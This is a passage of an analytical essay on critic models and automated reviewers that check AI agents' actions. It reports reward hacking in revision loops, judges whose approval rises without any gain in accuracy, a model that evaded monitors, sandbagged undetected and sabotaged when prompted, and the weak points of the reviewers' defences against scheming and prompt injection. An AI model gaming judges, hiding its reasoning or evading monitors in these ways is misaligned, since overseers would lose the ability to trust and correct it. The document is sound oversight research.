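| None | 21.6% | 10.4% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 23.3% | 16.1% | 20.2% |
| Kimi K3, untrained | 29.1% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 46.9% | 21.1% | 49.7% |

The trained critic did much better than Kimi K3, a far larger model, in two of the three tests. In the third, the difference was within the margin of error.

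The untrained critic lowered the score on ALFWorld, whereas SAG's untrained critic nearly tripled it for an agent with almost the same starting score. The setups differ in several ways, but it probably matters that SAG's critic chooses the next action and the harness runs it, while this critic can only give advice, which a 4B model has to understand and apply.

The trained critic also helped agents it had never worked with. On the supplied passages, it raised Kimi K3's score from 38.6% to 51.0%, while an untrained Kimi K3 critic lowered it to 30.2%. It is striking that a 4B model can usefully advise a much larger one, but the test had unusual constraints, such as a context of only 8,192 tokens and answers that had to match the reference text. Part of what the critic learned may be how to succeed under those constraints, for instance by telling the agent to stop searching and answer.

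Customer service is a better test of whether the advice generalises. On τ³-bench, the successor to τ²-Bench, the critic trained on Wikipedia questions raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 50.3% to 58.1% in retail and from 74.4% to 78.1% in airline, though the airline result is based on only 20 tasks. An untrained Kimi K3 critic did slightly better in retail, with 59.7%, but lowered the airline score to 62.5%. The critic trained on supplied passages failed to transfer to DeepDive, a set of web research questions, where it lowered the same agent's score from 48.8% to 44.5%.

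The agents usually asked for one critique, but their prompts encouraged them to ask. The ALFWorld prompt describes reviews as part of the normal workflow and instructs agents to use at least one, so this does not reliably test whether an agent knows when it needs help.

Polezhaev and colleagues report several cases in which calling the critic on a fixed schedule worked better than letting the agent choose when to call it. With one critique allowed per run, Qwen3.8-27B answered 19.1% of the Wikipedia questions correctly when it chose the moment and 25.9% when the critique always came at step 4. It scored 26.7% without a critic, so calling the critic when it chose to seems to have lowered its accuracy.

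Fixed schedules have a problem too, because moving the critique by one step can change the result. On the supplied passages, Qwen3-4B scored 17.8% when the critique came at step 3 and 30.9% when it came at step 4. In the airline tasks, advice at step 2 could stop an agent from pursuing a wrong record, but by step 3 it could be too late. Polezhaev and colleagues couldn't explain all such differences, and the best step for one agent wasn't always the best for another.

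The method suits tasks where the agent must still interact with something after receiving advice. On a self-contained mathematics problem, the critic could earn its reward by solving the problem and telling the agent to copy the answer.

### Critiques as training data for the acting agent

If critiques lead to better actions, an agent trained on those actions might need fewer critiques. SAG fine-tunes the agent on the final actions from its successful runs, without the critic's reasons. When Park and colleagues also had the critic rewrite the agent's reasoning to fit each corrected action, and trained the agent on both the reasoning and the actions, the results were slightly worse.

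After training on 134 tasks, the agent was frozen and tested on 140 new ones. It completed 43.4% of them without a critic, up from 25.7% before training, and 80.9% with the gated critic. Calls to the critic had halved, from 2.85 to 1.41 per task, but without it the agent would still have lost almost half of its successes.

SAG's training also needs a reliable signal of which runs succeeded. A simulated household provides one, but an airline would have to find out whether each customer got what she asked for. An agent that trains on runs wrongly marked as successes would learn the mistakes in them.

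Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, train both a critic and an acting agent, and put more work into the critiques themselves. They started with Qwen3-32B as the acting agent on 500 retail tasks from τ-bench, with five runs of each task. A group of model agents then judged every action in those runs. Some looked up the relevant rules and tools, and others checked for invented information, broken rules or the wrong tool. An action counts as valid only if it passes all three checks:

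$$y = \mathbf{1}[\text{nothing invented} \,\wedge\, \text{no rule broken} \,\wedge\, \text{right tool}].$$

The judging agents could see information that no critic has during a real run, such as the correct sequence of actions. The critic then learned to reproduce their verdicts and reasons using only what was known at each step. This is a sensible way to use reference answers, because the developer needs them only for the training tasks. However, some verdicts may be impossible to infer from the information available at that step, and a critic trained on them would learn to guess.

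The trained critics, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, raised far fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1, a general model given a prompt. The shares that Saeidi and colleagues report imply that GPT-4.1 objected to about 66% of valid actions, the 4B critic to 18% and the 8B critic to 15%. With Qwen3-32B as the acting agent, GPT-4.1's criticism lowered the average success rate from 31.7% to 22.8%. The trained critics left it about the same, at 31.8% and 30.4%, but made the agent more consistent. The share of tasks it completed in all four attempts rose from 11.5% to 15.9% with the 4B critic and to 19.5% with the 8B critic.

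In the next stage, Saeidi and colleagues repeated the 500 tasks with the critic checking each action, kept the successful runs and trained new acting agents on them. As a control, they trained other agents on successful runs made without a critic. The table shows the 8B agents' success rate in a single attempt, followed by the share of tasks they completed in all four attempts. Only the retail domain resembles the training tasks:

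| 8B agent | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Telehealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.1% / 5.2% | 13.5% / 8.0% | 31.9% / 5.6% | 32.5% / 20.0% |
| Trained on ordinary successes | 27.6% / 12.2% | 14.0% / 6.0% | 29.2% / 11.1% | 37.5% / 30.0% |
| Trained on criticised successes | 30.0% / 14.8% | 9.5% / 6.0% | 30.6% / 11.1% | 37.5% / 30.0% |
| The same, with the critic | 29.8% / 13.0% | 20.5% / 12.0% | 38.9% / 27.8% | 32.5% / 25.0% |

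In retail, most of the gain came from training on successful runs of any kind. The critic's involvement added two or three points, and the trained agent no longer needed the critic in that domain. In the airline and telecom domains, training alone did little or made results worse, while the critic helped a lot. In telehealth, the critic made results worse. The telecom and telehealth tests have only 18 and 20 tasks, so the increase from 11.1% to 27.8% in telecom is a difference of three tasks.

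The 4B agent did less well. Training lowered its success rate in the airline domain from 32.5% to 19.0%, and adding the critic recovered only part of the loss. Training an agent on one company's rules can evidently make it worse at following another's.

Trained agents also kept a criticised action about half as often as untrained ones. This makes a good critic more effective, but it also makes the agent more likely to drop a valid action when the critic wrongly objects. Even the 8B critic objected to about one valid action in seven.

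Polezhaev and colleagues tested the two kinds of training in the opposite order, starting with the acting agent. Reinforcement learning on MuSiQue's supplied passages raised Qwen3-4B from 21.6% to 49.7% without a critic. That is slightly better than the 46.9% the untrained agent reached with a trained critic, and it requires no extra calls after training. A developer who can train the acting agent on the task should probably do that first. A critic makes more sense when the agent is a commercial model the developer can't retrain, or when one critic has to serve several agents.

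The trained agent gained only 2.0 points from the critic that had learned from the original agent's mistakes. A new critic trained with the improved agent added 13.9 points, bringing the agent to 63.6%. Polezhaev and colleagues cite a method called ECHO, which trains the critic alongside the agent so that its feedback adapts as the agent changes. Without such a method, a developer who upgrades the acting agent may have to retrain the critic.

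## What a check tool can and cannot do for oversight

The airline agent gained nothing from trying to book a flight without checking for seats. When the critic objected, the agent ran the check and carried on. A quality check relies on this kind of cooperation. A safety check also has to work when the agent is pursuing something other than its task, and a critic that is good at checking quality may be bad at this.

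Anthropic lists four reasons why a coding agent might take a dangerous action. The agent might be overeager and, for example, use a credential it found. It might make an honest mistake about how much damage a command can do, follow instructions that an attacker planted in a web page, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned auto mode's classifier for overeagerness and honest mistakes because the company has real examples of both. It says it doesn't currently see agents pursuing their own goals.

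A critic's average miss rate is less useful to a developer when the agent isn't cooperating. Suppose ten kinds of dangerous action are equally common, and a critic misses 2% of nine kinds and 60% of the tenth. Its average miss rate is 7.8%, which is a fair forecast if the agent's errors are accidents. If something pushes the agent towards whatever the critic approves, the miss rate rises towards 60%. An attacker could cause this, but so could repeated revision against the same critic, without any bad intent.

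### What changes in the design

| Design choice | Quality check | Safety check |
|---|---|---|
| Who calls the critic | The agent can, when it is unsure | The harness, under a rule the agent can't change |
| Effect of an objection | Advice that the agent may reject | The action doesn't run |
| Who can change the critic's instructions | The developer, or a program that tunes them | People, through settings the agent can't reach |
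| Who sees the record | Mainly the acting agent | People too, in a log the agent can't edit |

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) explains why Codex doesn't let the agent doing the work approve its own actions. OpenAI trains that agent to complete tasks, so it is under pressure to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run.

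A drawback of a binding verdict is that the agent can't ignore bad objections. When Gemini reviewed its own mathematics, it did well partly because it ignored most of them. Anthropic is even stricter about a few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, which its classifier should never approve. Users who want to take one of these actions have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

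Neither the acting agent nor a program whose score depends on the critic's instructions should be able to change them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an early prototype in which one model rated code from 1 to 5 and another rewrote the rater's instructions to bring its ratings closer to human ones. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The rater then returned prose without any ratings, and the harness filled in a 3 for everything. Every component was behaving as specified, and the harness kept the new version because the average error had fallen from 0.96 to 0.92 points. The error fell because 3 was closer to the human average than the rater's usual 4s and 5s.

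Wahi's later system separates the powers to propose, judge and apply a change. If a fixed program rejects a change, that rejection overrides a model's approval. The evidence comes from a field report on small test suites, but the principle also applies to check tools. One of auto mode's default rules is to block an agent from changing its own permission settings.

Users can also weaken a safety check. In June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. Anthropic sets such rules aside in auto mode because they would let commands skip the classifier. OpenAI points out that the reviewer in Codex has nothing to review if the user has turned off approval requests.

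An agent needs to know why an action was denied to find a safer path, but over a long series of denials it also learns what the critic will accept. Wahi warns that an agent in a retry loop can end up satisfying the grader instead of doing the task. To limit this, Codex stops a run after repeated denials, and Claude Code hands control to a person after three denials in a row or 20 in total. If nobody is there to ask, Claude Code ends the process.

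### Revision that satisfies only the judge

In reward hacking, a system raises the score it is optimising without getting better at what the score was meant to measure. It is usually discussed in connection with training, but Pan, He and colleagues found it in a revision loop with no training (*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, 2024).

The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. One instance of a model scored each essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested improvements. A second instance of the same model then rewrote the essay, and the process repeated for five rounds. Three human graders scored each version against the same rubric, and no grader saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

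With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which stalled and then fell in the last round. Both kept rising only on the grammar and punctuation part of the rubric. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds.

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 grade each version without the preceding conversation, and those scores stayed close to the human ones. The researchers suggest that the author and judge fell for the same shortcuts because they were the same model. But if a fresh copy of that model didn't fall for them, the conversation itself must have contributed too. The gap was clear when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers. These results are a reason to give a critic a fresh context, though they come from a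 small experiment on models that are now obsolete.

Most of the tests with newer models use scientific papers. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), a single automated rewrite by GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Some of the edits were substantive, so the papers may have improved a little.

In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) ran ten rounds of review and revision on 984 papers, with Qwen3.6-35B as both reviewer and editor. One setting allowed only cosmetic edits, while another encouraged the editor to get the paper accepted by any means. They conclude that revising for the reviewer works "in specific scenarios". They report higher overall scores for 36% of the papers, so ten rounds of revision don't necessarily raise a judge's score.

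Revising work in response to one judge can also raise its score from a second judge. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), an agent revised papers in response to an AI reviewer and could run new experiments as well as edit the text. The papers' average score from a separate AI reviewer rose from 5.50 to 6.15. This score is better evidence of improvement than the first reviewer's, but the two reviewers may share some biases.

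*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that training a model on a judge's verdicts can raise its approval rate without making its answers more accurate. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics questions in a format that suppressed its reasoning, judged its own answers without a reference answer, and was trained on those judgments. The approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of right answers stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers also became more convincing to other models. A panel of judges from three model families accepted 55% of them, even though acceptance had to be unanimous.

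The agent's accuracy limits how large this gap can get. If the agent is right with probability $a$, and the judge accepts a share $m$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $f$ of right ones, then

$$\text{approval rate} - a = (1-a)m - af \le 1-a.$$

The same model was right 84% of the time when Zhou let it reason at length, so the gap could be at most 16 points. The actual gap was 8.6 points.

A judge told to recompute the answer accepted 72% of the wrong ones. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%. Committing first works well when a question has one correct answer to compare against, but a critic reading an essay or a travel plan has no such answer. Zhou also found the gap without training, when a program picked the candidate the judge rated highest. A check tool that selects among proposed actions does the same thing, so it could have this problem as soon as it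 is deployed.

### Error rates of deployed reviewers

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published miss rates for the reviewers that approve or block their coding agents' actions. Codex's reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort. Claude Code's reviewer was Sonnet 4.6 in the first two Claude Code tests below, and Anthropic doesn't name the model used in the other two.

| Reviewer | Source of the test cases | Dangerous actions missed |
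|---|---|---|
| Codex | Synthetic cases of overeagerness | 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7% |
| Claude Code | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | Attacks inserted into real coding runs by Apollo Research, a safety company | 7% |
| Claude Code | Dangerous commands shown to 1,053 paid testers | 11% |

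These rates can't be used to rank the reviewers, because each test used different cases. Even one reviewer's rate can change a lot depending on which cases are chosen. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering among the prompt injections, Codex's miss rate rose from 0.7% to 9.8%. They say most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block. The 7% rate on Apollo's attacks was 12% before Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the rate on real traffic.

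Claude Code's classifier had its highest miss rate on the only set of real dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

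An outside test suggests that safety depends only partly on a reviewer's miss rate. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even without auto mode or any approval prompts, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. In Codex, the reviewer cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Anthropic paid for this comparison with a competitor, and OpenAI updated its reviewer soon afterwards.

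False alarms are much rarer than misses, but a long run is still likely to have at least one. Claude Code's classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls, and Codex's reviewer denied 0.9% of requests that users had approved. Some of those denials may have been right, since users approve nearly everything. At Claude Code's rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about a third over 100 reviewed calls and 87% over 500. At Codex's rate, the chance over 500 is $1 - 0.991^{500}$, or about 99%.

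Codex sends only about 7% of its actions to the reviewer, so it would take roughly 7,000 actions to reach 500 reviews.

The rarity of dangerous actions also makes most alarms false. Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous, and a critic catches 83% of those and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest. In 10,000 calls, it stops about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. An agent can respond to the 40 wrong blocks by trying another approach. A person who had to read all 48 objections would see nearly five false alarms for each real one, and might stop reading carefully enough to catch the real ones.

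### The limits of reading an agent's reasoning

A quality critic can learn a lot from the acting agent's reasoning. In Critic-R, for example, the reasoning often showed that a search had failed. The reasoning is less reliable evidence for a safety check because the agent under review wrote it.

OpenAI monitors its models' reasoning, but its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

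Those findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so they show what it can do rather than what it tends to do unprompted. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned overall, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if those flags came from monitors that read its reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning is harder to read.

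When monitorability is lower, a clean reading is weaker evidence that a run is good. If a monitor finds warning signs in 80% of bad runs and almost never in good ones, a clean reading cuts the odds that a run is bad to a fifth of what they were. If it finds them in 40% of bad runs, a clean reading cuts the odds only to three fifths. In both cases, a warning sign is still strong evidence that a run is bad.

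Anthropic's classifier avoids this dependence by reading only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so they can't persuade the classifier, and tool results because they could contain planted instructions. Adding both back made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

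This design also has a drawback. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up. Anthropic regards checks on actions and monitoring of reasoning as complementary. A check on actions can stop a harmful command whatever the agent wrote beforehand, while monitoring its reasoning can reveal a bad intention behind actions that look harmless. But neither protects much against an agent that both hides its intentions and acts in ways that look harmless. Trębacz and colleagues say that Codex's reviewer doesn't protect against scheming, in which a model strategically conceals what it is trying to do.

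### Scarce attention and false assurance

The best argument for automated review is that people review routine actions poorly. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, although they reject 39% of the plans it shows them. In the study with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary prompt in each session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

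People may also review less carefully over longer periods. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents approved 27.9% of it in their earliest reviews and 42.4% in their latest. The rate at which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Better code could explain part of this trend.

An automated reviewer interrupts people less often, which frees their attention and gives them a much better chance of thinking about each question they do get. In a sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 720 would have interrupted someone under manual approval. The automated reviewer denied seven of those. The agent found another way in four cases, and the other three needed a person.

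People may take the reviewer's approval as proof that the work is safe. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, call such over-reliance a serious risk for OpenAI's code reviewer. They deliberately let this reviewer miss more faults to reduce false alarms, since developers tend to bypass a tool that raises too many. That is a sensible choice for a quality check, but it makes a clean review weaker evidence of safety.

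Adding a person who clicks through every prompt wouldn't fix this. In Anthropic's study, auto mode allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. With both checks in place, 110 of the 1,053 commands, or about 10%, would still have run. The testers might have been more careful on their own projects. Anthropic still recommends careful human review of high-stakes changes to production systems, and says auto mode can't replace it.
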